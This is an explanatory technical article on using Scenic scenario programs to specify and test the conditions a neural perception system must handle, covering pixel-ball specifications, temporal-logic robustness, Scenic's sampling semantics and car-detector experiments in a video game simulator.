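# Scenario Programs as Specifications of What a Perception System May See

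## Describing what a perception system may see

A perception component is the part of a machine that turns sensor data into estimates about the world. In a car it might take a camera image and return a box around every other vehicle. In an aircraft it might return the plane's distance from the runway centreline. The component is usually a neural network, and its input is an array of pixel values. But safety requirements are about things like cars, rain, runways and the time of day. A typical requirement would be that the system must detect any car within 40 metres, by day or night.

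A scenario program is a short piece of code that defines a probability distribution over scenes. A scene is one configuration of objects and conditions, with a concrete value for every feature. For example, a scene might contain a grey car 23 metres ahead, turned 4 degrees off the line of the road, at nine in the evening in light rain. A simulator turns the scene into an image, and engineers run the network on it. Because they know the scene, they also know the right answer. The same code can serve as a written statement of the conditions in which the network ought to work, but the statement is useful only if someone who didn't write it can check it.

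### Why a ball of pixels will not do

Neural network verification already has a standard way to describe inputs. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a specification as a condition on the input paired with a condition on the output. The task is to show that every input meeting the first condition leads to an output meeting the second. The input condition is usually a ball, the set of all images in which no pixel differs from a reference image by more than a small number ε. The usual output condition, as described in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), is that the network gives every image in the ball the same label as the reference. The field's yearly contest consists largely of such problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) gives the example of a handwritten-digit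 classifier with one input image, one ε and a time limit.

This form is poorly suited to describing "any car within 40 metres, by day or by night". If a black car photographed on a pale road is shifted sideways by its own width, a driver would hardly care, but thousands of pixels change from nearly black to nearly white or the reverse. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the smallest ε that admits the shifted picture is therefore close to 1, and at ε = 1 the ball contains every possible image, including television static. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, put the number of possible colour pictures of 1000 by 600 pixels at 256 to the power of 1,800,000, which has about 4.3 million digits.

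Darkness causes the same problem as movement. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball large enough to hold a night image also holds images that no camera can form. A guarantee over the ball therefore has little to do with night. In practice there will be no guarantee, because such an oversized set gives bounds too loose to prove anything, as Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*.

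The output half also has a problem. "Same label as the reference" requires a constant answer, but the correct distance to a car differs between a scene where it is 12 metres away and one where it is 38. The requirement has to refer to what is true in each scene, and a ball of pixels does not specify a scene. Balls still describe sensor noise and deliberate image tampering reasonably well. Dreossi and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrary pixel changes deserve attention from anyone worried about security, and their claim is about what should come first.

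### Scenes, likelihoods and scores

A scene s is drawn from a distribution P. The renderer R, the part of the simulator that makes sensor data, turns the scene into an image R(s), and the network f turns the image into an estimate f(R(s)). A requirement then compares the estimate with the true scene s. For the car detector, if s contains a car within 40 metres, then f(R(s)) must contain a box around it.

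The features that make up s span the semantic feature space, called "semantic" because each coordinate has a meaning outside the image. This space can be very small. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer a plane along a runway, in a space of six dimensions: two for the plane's position, one for its heading, and one each for cloud type, rain and time of day. Some renderers add their own randomness, as CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, does with rain. The random draw then has to count as another coordinate of s, or the same scene will give different images.

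P determines which scenes can occur and how often. Its support is the set of scenes that can occur, meaning those with nonzero probability, or nonzero density where features are continuous. In the taxiing program, the time of day is uniform between 6 am and 6 pm, so midnight lies outside the support and sampling will never produce it. The same program gives dry weather a probability of two thirds. Lowering that to one tenth would leave the support unchanged but make the test set mostly wet.

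Scores depend on this more than they appear to. For detectors, researchers usually report two rates:

- Precision is the share of the network's boxes that sit on a real object, or true detections divided by all detections.
- Recall is the share of real objects that get a box, or true detections divided by all objects present.

A network that draws 90 boxes in images containing 100 cars, with 81 of the boxes correct, has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.81. Incorrect boxes lower precision, and missed cars lower recall. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least an amount set by convention. Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.95 by day and 0.60 by night, with the same number of cars per image. If P makes one scene in ten a night scene, overall recall is 0.915. If P makes half of the scenes night scenes, overall recall is 0.775, even though the network and the support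 are the same.

So a score means little without the distribution P behind it. *Scenic* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), the paper on the main language for such programs, describes a program as specifying the distribution of environments in which the system should work correctly with high probability. That probability is taken over P, so a reviewer who disputes the share of night scenes in P is also disputing the claim that the system works correctly with high probability.

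### Testing, falsification and proof

Testing means choosing some scenes, often by drawing them from P, and counting failures. In falsification, an algorithm searches for a scene in which the system violates its requirement. Such a scene, together with its simulation, is a counterexample, and a single one shows that the system can fail in the simulator. If a search finds none, a different search or a larger budget still might. A proof is stronger because it is a mathematical argument that covers every input in a declared set, including inputs nobody has run.

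*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) counts best-effort simulation searches as "formal verification" if they start from a formal specification. A system called "verified" in this literature may therefore have been tested by such a search rather than proved correct. The contest that Kaulen and colleagues describe is stricter. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for running out of time, and it loses 150 for a wrong answer.

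The steering experiment by Ghalan and colleagues shows what proof adds and what it depends on. They trained two small steering networks for each of two simulated roads, one on clear weather only and the other also on fog, night and low sun. At fixed camera positions along each route, they rendered a clear image and a degraded one, and declared the input set to be every blend of the two. A proof tool then computed how far the steering could drift on average along the route, as a fraction of the drift that would use up the spare room in the lane. On the second road, an urban arterial, the calculation covered 133 positions at once and took minutes. Testing just ten strengths of fog at each position would mean driving 10^133 combinations.

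For the network trained on clear weather, the drift was 0.69 of the tolerance at full fog but 1.01 at the worst blend, which was at 41% strength. Under low sun, it was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at 60%. A proof restricted to the rendered images would have wrongly certified the network in both conditions, and the wider input set avoided this mistake. The paper presents these as failures between the test cases, which is a little generous because ordinary driving tests had already caught the same network leaving its lane on every simulated lap in full fog and in full low sun.

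The other network on that road kept its lane on every lap in fog and at night, but the tool could not certify it in either condition. The declared set allowed the fog to jump to a different strength at each camera position, and some of these patterns do push the drift past the limit, to about 1.2 times the tolerance. No weather setting in the simulator varies like that along a road. Certification failed because the declared set included conditions the car could not meet, not because of an error in the mathematics.

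### A requirement with a number attached

Some of a perception network's errors don't affect whether the whole system meets its requirements. Dreossi and colleagues tested the network in an emergency braking system on synthetic road images, varying the distance of the car ahead, its sideways position, and the brightness. One misclassified image showed a car too far away to be a hazard. Another showed a car slightly on the wrong side of the road and close enough to threaten a collision. Only the second kind of error bears on the whole system's requirement to stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle throughout the drive.

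Requirements of this sort describe a run over time, and researchers write many of them in metric temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals that can include deadlines. Its two main operators are "always" (□), which means that a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually" (◇), which means that it holds at some moment. A subscript can set a time limit. Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the plane within 1.5 metres of the centreline, which is written □(d ≤ 1.5), where d is the plane's distance from the centreline. For runs that began off to one side, Fremont and colleagues used a weaker formula, ◇≤10 □(d ≤ 1.5), which requires the plane to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and then stay there.

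*Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) replaces the true-or-false verdict with a number, the robustness value. The paper motivates this with two signals that both satisfy a formula, one comfortably and one so narrowly that a little noise would break it. The robustness value is positive when the run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it, and its size gives the margin. Each basic condition contributes its signed distance from the boundary, here 1.5 − d. "Always" takes the smallest value over time, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" flips the sign.

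Take an invented run in which the plane swings out to 1.9 metres and then recovers:

| Time (s) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation d (m) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Margin 1.5 − d (m) | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Under □(d ≤ 1.5), the value is the smallest margin, 1.5 − 1.9 = −0.4, so the run violates the requirement. Under the weaker formula, the smallest margins from each starting moment in the first 10 seconds to the end are −0.4, −0.4 and 0.3. "Eventually" takes the largest of these, so the value is 0.3 and the same run passes.

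Because the robustness value has a size of 0.4 metres, any other run that stays less than 0.4 metres from this one at every moment also violates □(d ≤ 1.5). The value is exact only if nothing worse happened between the readings in the table, and Fainekos and Pappas devote part of their paper to the conditions under which sampled readings are enough. A value of exactly zero does not settle whether the run satisfies or violates the formula. The contest literature uses "robustness" differently, and there a robustness threshold is the radius ε of a pixel ball.

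Replacing a pass/fail requirement with a number lets a search distinguish a near miss from a comfortable pass. The lecture slides *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021) replace "the distance to the obstacle always exceeds δ" with the smallest value of distance minus δ over the run. An optimiser then lowers that value until it falls below zero. The toolkit VerifAI automates this kind of search.

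### Where the semantic approach came from

Much of this framing goes back to Seshia and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2016 and reached a wider readership in July 2022 as *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* in *Communications of the ACM*. They divide a verification problem into a system, an environment and a property, and name modelling the environment as the first of five challenges. For a device driver, engineers can let the environment do anything that a few rules permit, and little harm results if the model allows too much. For rush-hour traffic, however, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and an environment that permits everything produces so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

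They also doubted that anyone could write a formal specification for a component that recognises pedestrians, and proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead. For generating test inputs, they wanted a hard constraint on which inputs are legal, a soft constraint that keeps them similar to real ones, and a requirement on how random they are. The hard constraint is close to what the support of a scenario program does, and the other two concern the program's distribution.

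In 2018, Dreossi and colleagues applied the idea to attacks on neural networks, calling it a "semantic modification space". Their attack changes the scene, for example by moving the car or dimming the light, whereas the standard attack adjusts pixels until the label changes. The survey *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) gives the formal version from the same line of work: an abstract space of scenes, a function that measures how similar two scenes are, and a definition of an adversarial input as one that makes the whole system violate its specification. By then, Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues (2019), in *VERIFAI*, called the set their toolkit searches a "semantic feature space".

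### Three ways to define the input space

The most conservative method starts with a real image and applies a fixed transformation whose parameters have stated ranges. Durand and colleagues do this for camera movement. If the camera turns by up to 10 degrees, for example, geometry gives a formula for every pixel as a function of the angle, and a proof tool can bound the network's output over the whole range. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) extends the approach to several transformations acting on several objects in view. Proof remains possible with this method, but it covers few kinds of variation. Durand and colleagues assume a mostly flat subject, such as a road sign or runway markings, with nothing passing in front of it, and turning the camera cannot add a new object, such as a second car.

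A subtler weakness of weather formulas is that their images can look right to a person but be wrong for the network. Before settling on blends, Ghalan and colleagues tried a standard physical formula for fog. It matched the simulator's fog images fairly well, explaining about 85% of the variation in the road area, but they abandoned it because the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. This is a concern for every method that generates images.

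The second method is a scenario program with a simulator behind it, most often written in Scenic, a probabilistic programming language for writing such programs. It can add a second car, rain and the time of day. In nearly all present work it does not provide proof, because engineers treat the renderer that turns a scene into an image as a black box. It is also subject to the sim-to-real gap, the difference between a system's behaviour on simulated and on real input for the same scene.

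The remaining option is a learned generator, a neural network trained on photographs or recordings to produce images from a code or a description. Its images may be closer to what a camera records, but the coordinates of its code do not necessarily correspond to anything that has a name.

### Five questions for an auditor

In Seshia's slides, training data from Scenic are "more controllable, interpretable". That is a claim about readers as much as about code, and it needs a test. In ordinary formal methods, as *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains, engineers write down a specification of the environment to make their assumptions explicit. Whether a given specification achieves this comes down to five questions:

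1. Can a reviewer read what it includes?
2. Can a reviewer take a particular scene, such as a motorcycle at dusk on a wet road, and test whether it is included?
3. Can a reviewer see what is missing?
4. Can a reviewer find out how likely each scene is?
5. Can a reviewer compare two versions and say what changed?

The pixel ball does surprisingly well on some of these. Anyone can read an image and an ε, checking membership takes one subtraction per pixel, and if two balls are centered on the same image, the one with the larger ε contains the other. But the ball describes only pixels. It assigns no likelihoods, and a reviewer could not tell from it that every reference photograph was taken in June.

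The third question is hard for any method to answer, because a feature that nobody thought of does not appear in the text. A feature that somebody did think of can be missing too. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, but removed it for simplicity after finding that its effect on TaxiNet was negligible. They recorded this in a footnote to the paper. A reviewer with only the finished program could not tell whether they had tested tyre marks and dismissed them or had never considered them.

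## How a Scenic program defines a distribution over scenes

Scenic code looks much like Python. A program lists the objects in a scene, gives a range for each feature that should vary, and adds conditions that every scene must meet. Fremont and colleagues wrote many of their examples for Grand Theft Auto V, a video game they used as a driving simulator. The program below, in the same style, describes a badly parked car on a rainy evening.

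```
1  model scenic.simulators.gta.model
2  param time = 21 * 60
3  param weather = 'RAIN'
4  ego = Car
5  kerbPoint = OrientedPoint on visible curb
6  tilt = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(5, 15) deg
7  parked = Car left of kerbPoint by 1, facing tilt relative to roadDirection
8  require (distance to parked) < 25
```

### A badly parked car, line by line

Line 1 loads a world model, a library of definitions for one simulator. Scenic itself contains only general geometry, so this library defines `Car`, `curb` and `roadDirection`. Lines 2 and 3 set the time, in minutes after midnight, and the weather.

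Line 4 creates the ego, the object from whose viewpoint the simulator renders the image. The line specifies no position or heading, so the defaults in the library's definition of `Car` place the ego at a uniformly random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic there.

Line 5 picks a random point on the part of the kerb visible to the ego. An `OrientedPoint` has a direction as well as a position, and this one takes its direction from the road. Line 6 draws an angle between 5 and 15 degrees and gives it a random sign. The parked car therefore points slightly towards or away from the kerb, and a car parallel to the kerb is outside the support.

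In line 7, `left of` and `facing` are specifiers, phrases that each fix one or more properties of an object. The distance in `left of kerbPoint by 1` is measured to the side of the car, not its centre, so the centre's position depends on the car's width, which depends on the randomly chosen model. In an ordinary language, the programmer would have to draw the model first, halve its width and add a metre. Scenic works out these dependencies, so the specifiers can come in any order. If two of them fix the same property, or each needs the other's result, Scenic reports an error. Line 8 rules out every scene in which the parked car is 25 metres or more from the ego.

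Most of this is easy to read, but small omissions can change the scenes a program describes. Without the words `relative to roadDirection`, the angle in line 7 would be measured from north, and on an east–west street the car would stand across the lane. Reusing a random variable can also cause mistakes. After `x = Range(0, 1)`, the pair `(x, x)` contains the same number twice, so it always lies on the diagonal of the unit square. A programmer who wants two independent draws has to write `resample(x)` for the second. If two cars share one random angle without `resample`, they always turn by the same amount.

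A programmer can also start from one fixed scene and vary it, which is useful when the scene comes from real data. The statement `mutate parked` adds Gaussian noise to the car's position and heading, with default standard deviations of 1 metre in each direction and 5 degrees. Gaussian noise has no cut-off, so the support becomes a weaker description of the scenes. In principle the car can be anywhere the requirements allow, although only about 0.3% of draws move it more than 3 metres along a given axis.

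### What the defaults add

A reviewer who reads only these eight lines will miss part of the specification. In the game's world model, the type of car is uniform over 13 models, and its colour follows statistics on real cars. The version of Scenic that Fremont and colleagues describe also enforces three requirements that don't appear in the program: every object must lie inside the workspace (the region where objects may be), must not overlap another object, and must be visible from the ego unless the programmer switches that check off.

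These hidden rules can change what a line of the program means. One of the paper's examples places a car 20 to 40 metres ahead of the ego and up to 10 metres to either side. But the library gives every `Car`, including the ego, a visible distance of 30 metres. A car counts as visible if part of its bounding box, the rectangle around it, is in view. A car 4.5 metres long therefore passes only if its centre is less than about 32 metres ahead, and Scenic rejects the rest, roughly two draws in five. Someone who relied on this line alone would wrongly expect the test set to contain cars 38 metres ahead. (The paper uses both `viewDistance` and `visibleDistance`. This example assumes they are the same property, as the paper's program for a line of cars suggests by raising the ego's `visibleDistance` to 60.)

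### Agents that move

For scenes that unfold over time, a programmer gives an object a behaviour, which is a function that runs alongside the simulation. At each time step it issues actions, such as a throttle or steering setting, and then pauses until the next step. For example, to make the parked car pull out as the ego approaches, the programmer can attach a behaviour that waits until the ego is within 15 metres and then follows the lane.

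Behaviours can make random choices too, and where a choice occurs in the code determines how often it is made. In one of the paper's examples, a car brakes when a pedestrian is closer than a random threshold between 4 and 7 metres. The behaviour draws the threshold once, when it starts, but draws a new braking strength at every step while the car is braking. Moving one line into or out of the loop would change the kind of driver the program describes.

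Interrupts let a programmer add a complication without rewriting the basic behaviour. A car can follow its lane, brake when something comes within 5 metres, and then resume where it left off. If several interrupts apply, the later ones in the code take precedence. The programmer can also impose conditions on the whole run with `require always` and `require eventually`, which work like the temporal-logic operators of the same names.

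A program can combine whole scenarios in the same way. It might choose between a car running a red light, a jaywalker and a parked car, with weights 2, 1 and 1. Each scenario can have preconditions, and Scenic chooses only among those whose preconditions hold. On a road with no shoulder, where the parked car is impossible, the probability of the car running a red light rises from one half to two thirds. The final probabilities therefore depend on the map as well as the weights in the code.

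For moving agents, a Scenic program outputs a starting scene and a policy, a rule that gives each agent's next actions based on the history so far. The simulator's physics determines what those actions do, so a car's path, and even the set of possible runs, depends partly on software outside the program.

### No branching on random values

An `if` statement or a loop can't depend on a random value, except in behaviours and the code that combines scenarios. A programmer can't write "if it is raining, add a pedestrian" as an ordinary `if` statement, or use a random number to set how many times a loop adds a car. According to the Scenic documentation, this restriction makes sampling more efficient, and programmers can often work around it. For example, a program in Scenic's *Composing Scenarios* puts the ego on a random two-lane road by first filtering the map's roads to those with two lanes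 and then picking one uniformly, so it never has to test a random road.

Scenic is efficient because it analyses a program before sampling from it. It first converts the code into a graph of random expressions and their dependencies, as Fremont and colleagues explain in the journal version of their paper. The car's position, for instance, might depend on a point on the kerb and on the car's width. Because random values cannot affect which branch the program takes, Scenic can build the whole graph before it draws any values. It can then search the graph for known geometric patterns and use them to rule out positions that cannot meet the program's requirements.

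The restriction also helps human reviewers. In a static program without sub-scenarios, every scene contains the same list of objects and only their properties vary, so reviewers don't have to trace which lines ran.

### Draw, discard, renormalise

The formal meaning of a program has two steps. First, run the code without its requirements and make a random choice wherever it contains a distribution. This gives an initial distribution P₀ over scenes. Then discard every run that breaks a requirement and rescale the probabilities of the rest so that they add up to 1. If C is the set of scenes that meet all the requirements, the program's distribution is

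P(s) = P₀(s) / P₀(C) for s in C, and P(s) = 0 otherwise.

In Fremont and colleagues' simplest example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5. This requirement removes the lower half of the range and leaves x uniform between 0.5 and 1, which is probably what most readers expect.

Suppose a program places two cars, treated as points, independently and uniformly on a straight road 100 metres long, and requires them to be more than 20 metres apart. All possible pairs of positions form a square with sides of 100 metres. The acceptable pairs form two right-angled triangles in opposite corners, with short sides of 80 metres and a combined area of 80² = 6,400 square metres. Scenic therefore accepts 64% of draws.

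The chance of acceptance depends on the first car's position. A first car at one end of the road rules out only 20 metres for the second car, while one in the middle rules out 20 metres on each side. The first car's probability density at position x is therefore 0.01 × a(x) / 0.64, where a(x) is the chance that the second car is placed far enough away.

| First car's position | a(x) | Density before (per metre) | Density after (per metre) |
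|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m or 100 m | 0.80 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 10 m or 90 m | 0.70 | 0.0100 | 0.0109 |
| 20 m to 80 m | 0.60 | 0.0100 | 0.0094 |

The first car is now a third more likely to be in a stretch near an end of the road than in an equally long stretch in the middle, although the code contains no rule about the ends. The effect grows with the required gap. If the gap were 80 metres, the first car would never appear in the middle 60 metres of the road.

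A different program could place the first car uniformly and then draw the second from the remaining road. It would have the same support, but the first car's density would stay at 0.01 everywhere. A reviewer who checks only which scenes are possible could not tell the two programs apart. The reviewer has to calculate how likely each scene is, or draw a large sample and count.

### What it costs to draw a scene

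Scenic implements the definition almost directly, using rejection sampling. It draws a scene, checks the requirements, and starts again if any of them fails. This gives exactly the right distribution, but it is slow when the requirements are hard to meet. The two-car example needs an average of 1/0.64, or about 1.6, draws per scene. If the requirements contradicted each other, the sampler would run forever.

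In practice, Scenic stops trying to generate a scene after a limited number of attempts, and its programming reference gives the default limit as 2,000. If only one attempt in a thousand meets the requirements, all 2,000 will fail about 14% of the time.

To waste fewer draws, Scenic first prunes the space of positions. Fremont and colleagues describe four methods:

- **Containment.** If a car must lie entirely on the road, its centre can't be too close to the edge. For a car 1.8 metres wide on a road 7 metres wide, Scenic can shave 0.9 metres off each side before it draws a position.
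- **Orientation.** Some programs limit both the distance between two cars and the angle between them. If an oncoming car has to be within 50 metres, Scenic can drop any stretch of road with no suitably angled road within that distance.
- **Size.** Three lanes of traffic side by side will not fit on a narrow street. Scenic keeps a narrow stretch only where another piece of road is close enough to hold some of the cars.
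- **Reachability.** If a car must enter a junction within 10 seconds and can't exceed 15 metres per second, it has to start within 150 metres of the junction.

All four remove only positions that would have led to rejection anyway, so they affect how long sampling takes but not the distribution, and a reviewer can ignore them.

Fremont and colleagues report that every reasonable scenario they tried needed at most several hundred attempts and produced a scene within a few seconds. They also report that pruning cut the number of attempts by a factor of 3 or more in some cases. They give little evidence for that factor, since the appendix that the conference paper cites for details covers the car detector and includes no pruning measurements. For still images, the rejected attempts hardly matter, because drawing a scene and rendering it took several seconds at most. Requirements on moving scenes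 waste more computation, because a run may break one only after the simulator has done most of its work, and Scenic then discards the whole simulation.

### What a soft requirement promises

Scenic has a soft requirement, written `require[p]`, for conditions that should hold in most scenes but not all. Scenic enforces the condition with probability p and ignores it otherwise. Fremont and colleagues suggest using it to make sure that at least 90% of training images show a car driving on the right-hand side of the road.

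That rule does not specify what happens after a rejection. Suppose p is 0.9 and the condition is true in 10% of draws. If Scenic decides once whether to enforce the condition and keeps that decision until it accepts a scene, the condition is enforced in 90% of scenes and holds by chance in a tenth of the rest. It therefore holds in 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 of accepted scenes.

The result is very different if Scenic decides afresh at each attempt whether to enforce the condition. In 10% of attempts the condition is true, and the attempt succeeds whether or not Scenic enforces it. In another 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, the condition is false but Scenic ignores it, so the attempt also succeeds. The condition therefore holds in 0.10 / 0.19, or about 53%, of accepted scenes. Most attempts that enforce the condition fail and so add no scenes to the data.

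The documentation and the formal definition disagree on how soft requirements work. According to *Scene Generation*, a page of the version 2 documentation, Scenic first decides which soft requirements to enforce, then draws values. After a rejection, it draws new values but keeps the same decision, so the condition holds with probability 91%. In the formal definition by Fremont and colleagues, the choice to enforce is part of each run, and runs that break an enforced requirement are discarded before the probabilities are rescaled. Taken literally, this definition gives a probability of 53%, even though the same appendix states that the condition will hold with probability at least p.

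With q as the share of draws in which the condition is true, the first procedure gives p + (1 − p)q and the second gives q / (1 − p + pq). For p = 0.9:

| Condition true in draws (q) | Decision kept until a scene is accepted | Decision redrawn at each attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 9.2% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 30% | 93% | 81% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% |

The second procedure meets the "at least 90%" guarantee only if the condition already holds in at least about 47% of draws. It falls furthest short for rare conditions, which are most likely to need a soft requirement.

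Even under the documented procedure, `require[0.9]` means only that at least 90% of scenes meet the condition. A reader needs q to know whether the actual rate is 91% or 99%. If the program has other requirements, q is calculated only among draws that meet them. A reviewer would do better to ask what share of a few thousand sampled scenes meets the condition.

### What Scenic leaves to the simulator

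Unlike the car's position, the rain in line 3 of the parked-car program is a global parameter. Fremont and colleagues state that global parameters have no semantics in Scenic. If the program gives a distribution for a parameter, Scenic draws a value from it. Scenic records the value with the scene and passes it to the simulator, which determines what it means. In Grand Theft Auto V, `'RAIN'` is one of 14 weather types, and the game determines how wet the road looks and how far the camera can see.

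As a result, Scenic can't check whether such values make sense together. It doesn't let two cars occupy the same space, but it accepts a program that combines midnight with the game's weather type `'EXTRASUNNY'`. A reviewer can tell from the program how often it rains, but needs the rendered images to see what the rain looks like.

*GzScenic*, a 2021 paper from outside the Scenic project on using Scenic with the robot simulator Gazebo, likewise describes the predefined models as the place for everything specific to a simulator and to the system under test. But Scenic also has a general driving library that defines lanes, cars, pedestrians and common manoeuvres, and a program written for it can run in any simulator that supports the library. Fremont and colleagues show one program producing scenes in both CARLA and LGSVL, another driving simulator, with the same layout rules but different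 images.

A programmer can also let an outside search algorithm, such as one in VerifAI, choose some values, and the program then does not need to define a distribution for them.

### Solid shapes and hidden cars

Before version 3, Scenic modeled the world in two dimensions, with every object a rectangle seen from above. This worked for cars on a road but not for a chair pushed under a table, because the two rectangles overlapped and Scenic treated them as a collision. Vin, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023), in *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0*, replaced the rectangles with three-dimensional meshes, which follow an object's real outline. Exact geometry is slow to compute, so Scenic checks for easy cases first, which can speed up sampling by a factor of 10 to 1,000.

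The researchers tested the new version on a robot vacuum cleaner, which had to cover more than a third of a furnished room within 5 minutes. The robot could now start under the coffee table, and toys could lie under the dining table. They ran 25 simulations for each of six toy counts, from 0 to 16. Performance fell as the number of toys increased, and with 16 toys the robot failed in 44% of runs.

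The more important change for perception concerns visibility. Version 2 checked only whether the corners of an object's bounding box fell inside the viewer's field of view, so a car behind a building counted as visible. Version 3 traces rays from the viewer to the object and checks whether anything blocks them. Vin and colleagues demonstrate this with a car that approaches a junction behind a row of buildings. Version 2 would have labelled the hidden car as visible, and a detector trained on such labels would learn to report cars hidden from view. In earlier projects, researchers had to remove these images by hand.

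The correction also means that the same program can describe different scenes in different versions of Scenic, so a reviewer needs to know the version as well as the code. For example, a program that requires the ego to see a car allows the hidden car in version 2 but excludes it in version 3.

Version 3 also accepts requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events over time. For example, a single statement with the word `until` can now require that neither car A nor car B enters a junction before car C. This used to take an eight-line function, so such conditions are now much easier to check by eye.

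Plain words can still be ambiguous, however. An aeroplane in the air that is "facing toward" a runway might be level or might be pointing its nose down at it. Vin and colleagues gave `facing toward` the first meaning and added `facing directly toward` for the second. While writing a formal grammar for the language, they also found ambiguities that nobody had noticed before.

The current documentation covers Scenic 3.x, in which line 4 of the parked-car program would read `ego = new Car`. Driving remains a major use. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving systems, uses Scenic programs with ranges for features such as the ego's target speed and braking force. It notes that Scenic works with the driving simulators CARLA and MetaDrive.

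### Paracosm and M-SDL

Fremont and colleagues, who developed Scenic and so are not neutral, compare it with two other languages for describing driving scenarios. Paracosm describes scenes whose parts react to one another in step, but by their account it has neither probability distributions nor declarative constraints (conditions that a programmer states without saying how to satisfy them). The Measurable Scenario Description Language (M-SDL), from the company Foretellix, does have such constraints and can combine smaller scenarios into larger ones. Distributions are optional in M-SDL, and from a program without one, a reviewer can determine which scenes are allowed but not how likely each of them is.

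## Testing and retraining a car detector in a video game world

SqueezeDet is a small neural network that finds cars in road images quickly enough to run in a moving vehicle. When Fremont and colleagues introduced the Scenic language in 2019, they used scenario programs written in it to test SqueezeDet in chosen conditions, improve it on a rare kind of scene, and find out why it had failed on one particular image. The detector is now long out of date and its scores are mainly of historical interest, but these experiments set the pattern for much of the later work with Scenic.

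### Getting scenes into the game

Grand Theft Auto V is closed-source and has no format for describing a scene, so the researchers wrote a plugin that calls the game's internal functions to place the cars and camera and set the clock and weather. The game rendered each scene at 1920 by 1200 pixels, and they shrank the image to 1248 by 384, the input size SqueezeDet takes.

The researchers also had to make their own road map. They started with a bird's-eye picture of the game world, turned the roads white and everything else black, and ran edge detection to find the kerbs. To estimate the direction of traffic, they drew a line from each kerb point to the nearest point on the opposite kerb and assumed that cars travel at right angles to it. The map had errors, so some scenes put cars on pavements or central reservations. The researchers removed those images by hand, a filtering step that was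 not part of the program.

A predicted box counted as correct if the area it shared with the true box was more than half the total area the two boxes covered.

### Sunny noon and rainy midnight

For the first experiment, the researchers wrote four general programs, for scenes with one, two, three and four cars. The cars had to face within 10 degrees of the road direction, and everything else followed the defaults. The programs supplied 4,000 training images and 200 test images. The researchers then fixed the time and weather to make two narrower test sets, one at noon in sunshine and one at midnight in rain.

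| Test scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Noon, sunny | 85.7% | 94.3% |
| Midnight, rain | 72.8% | 92.8% |

Recall hardly changed, so the detector still found the cars on rainy nights. But it drew many more false boxes, either where there was no car or as duplicates on the same car. The scores imply roughly 16 false boxes for every 100 cars in good conditions and 35 in bad ones.

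The gap between good and bad conditions is too large to be explained by sampling error, but the gap between generic and good conditions could easily be. The generic and good scores differ by only 2.6 percentage points, and the generic test set contains about 500 cars, which gives its precision a standard error of about 1.6 points.

Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set may have had too few rainy nights, since their default weather makes rain less likely than sunshine. Darkness was not scarce, because the journal version gives the time of day as uniform over 24 hours. But the test changed the time and the weather together, so it can't separate the effect of rain from the effect of darkness. Two more test sets, one for a dry midnight and one for a rainy noon, would have separated them, and each needed only a one-line change. The researchers also did not retrain the detector with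 more rainy nights, so their explanation is untested.

### Partly hidden cars

The second experiment was about training. Cars that partly hide other cars are difficult for a detector, and the researchers wanted to know whether adding more of them to the training set would help without making the set larger. Their program, with the variables renamed, looks like this:

```
1  model scenic.simulators.gta.model
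2  angle = Range(-10, 10) deg
3  ego = Car with roadDeviation angle
4  front = Car visible, with roadDeviation resample(angle)
5  side = Uniform(-1, 1) * Range(1.25, 2.75)
6  Car beyond front by (side, Range(4, 10)),
7      with roadDeviation resample(angle)
```

`roadDeviation` is a car's angle to the road. `beyond` follows the camera's line of sight, so lines 5 and 6 put a second car 4 to 10 metres behind the first, as viewed from the camera, and 1.25 to 2.75 metres to one side.

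No line of the program requires the cars to overlap in the image. Suppose two box-shaped cars, each 1.8 metres wide and 4.5 metres long, are parallel to the line of sight, with their centres 20 and 27 metres from the camera. The front car hides part of the other only if the sideways shift between them is less than about 2.4 metres. In that arrangement, about a quarter of draws would show two cars with a gap between them. Cars seen at an angle look wider and overlap more often. The program produces far more overlap than random placement does, but "partly hidden cars" is not an exact description of its support.

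For comparison, Fremont and colleagues used Driving in the Matrix, an existing dataset of screenshots taken at intervals while the game's own AI drove around at random. They trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images, then replaced 250 (5%) with images from the program above and trained again. They repeated this eight times with different random selections.

| Score (%) | All training images from Matrix | 5% replaced |
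|---|---|---|
| Precision, hidden cars | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Recall, hidden cars | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |
| Precision, original test set | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
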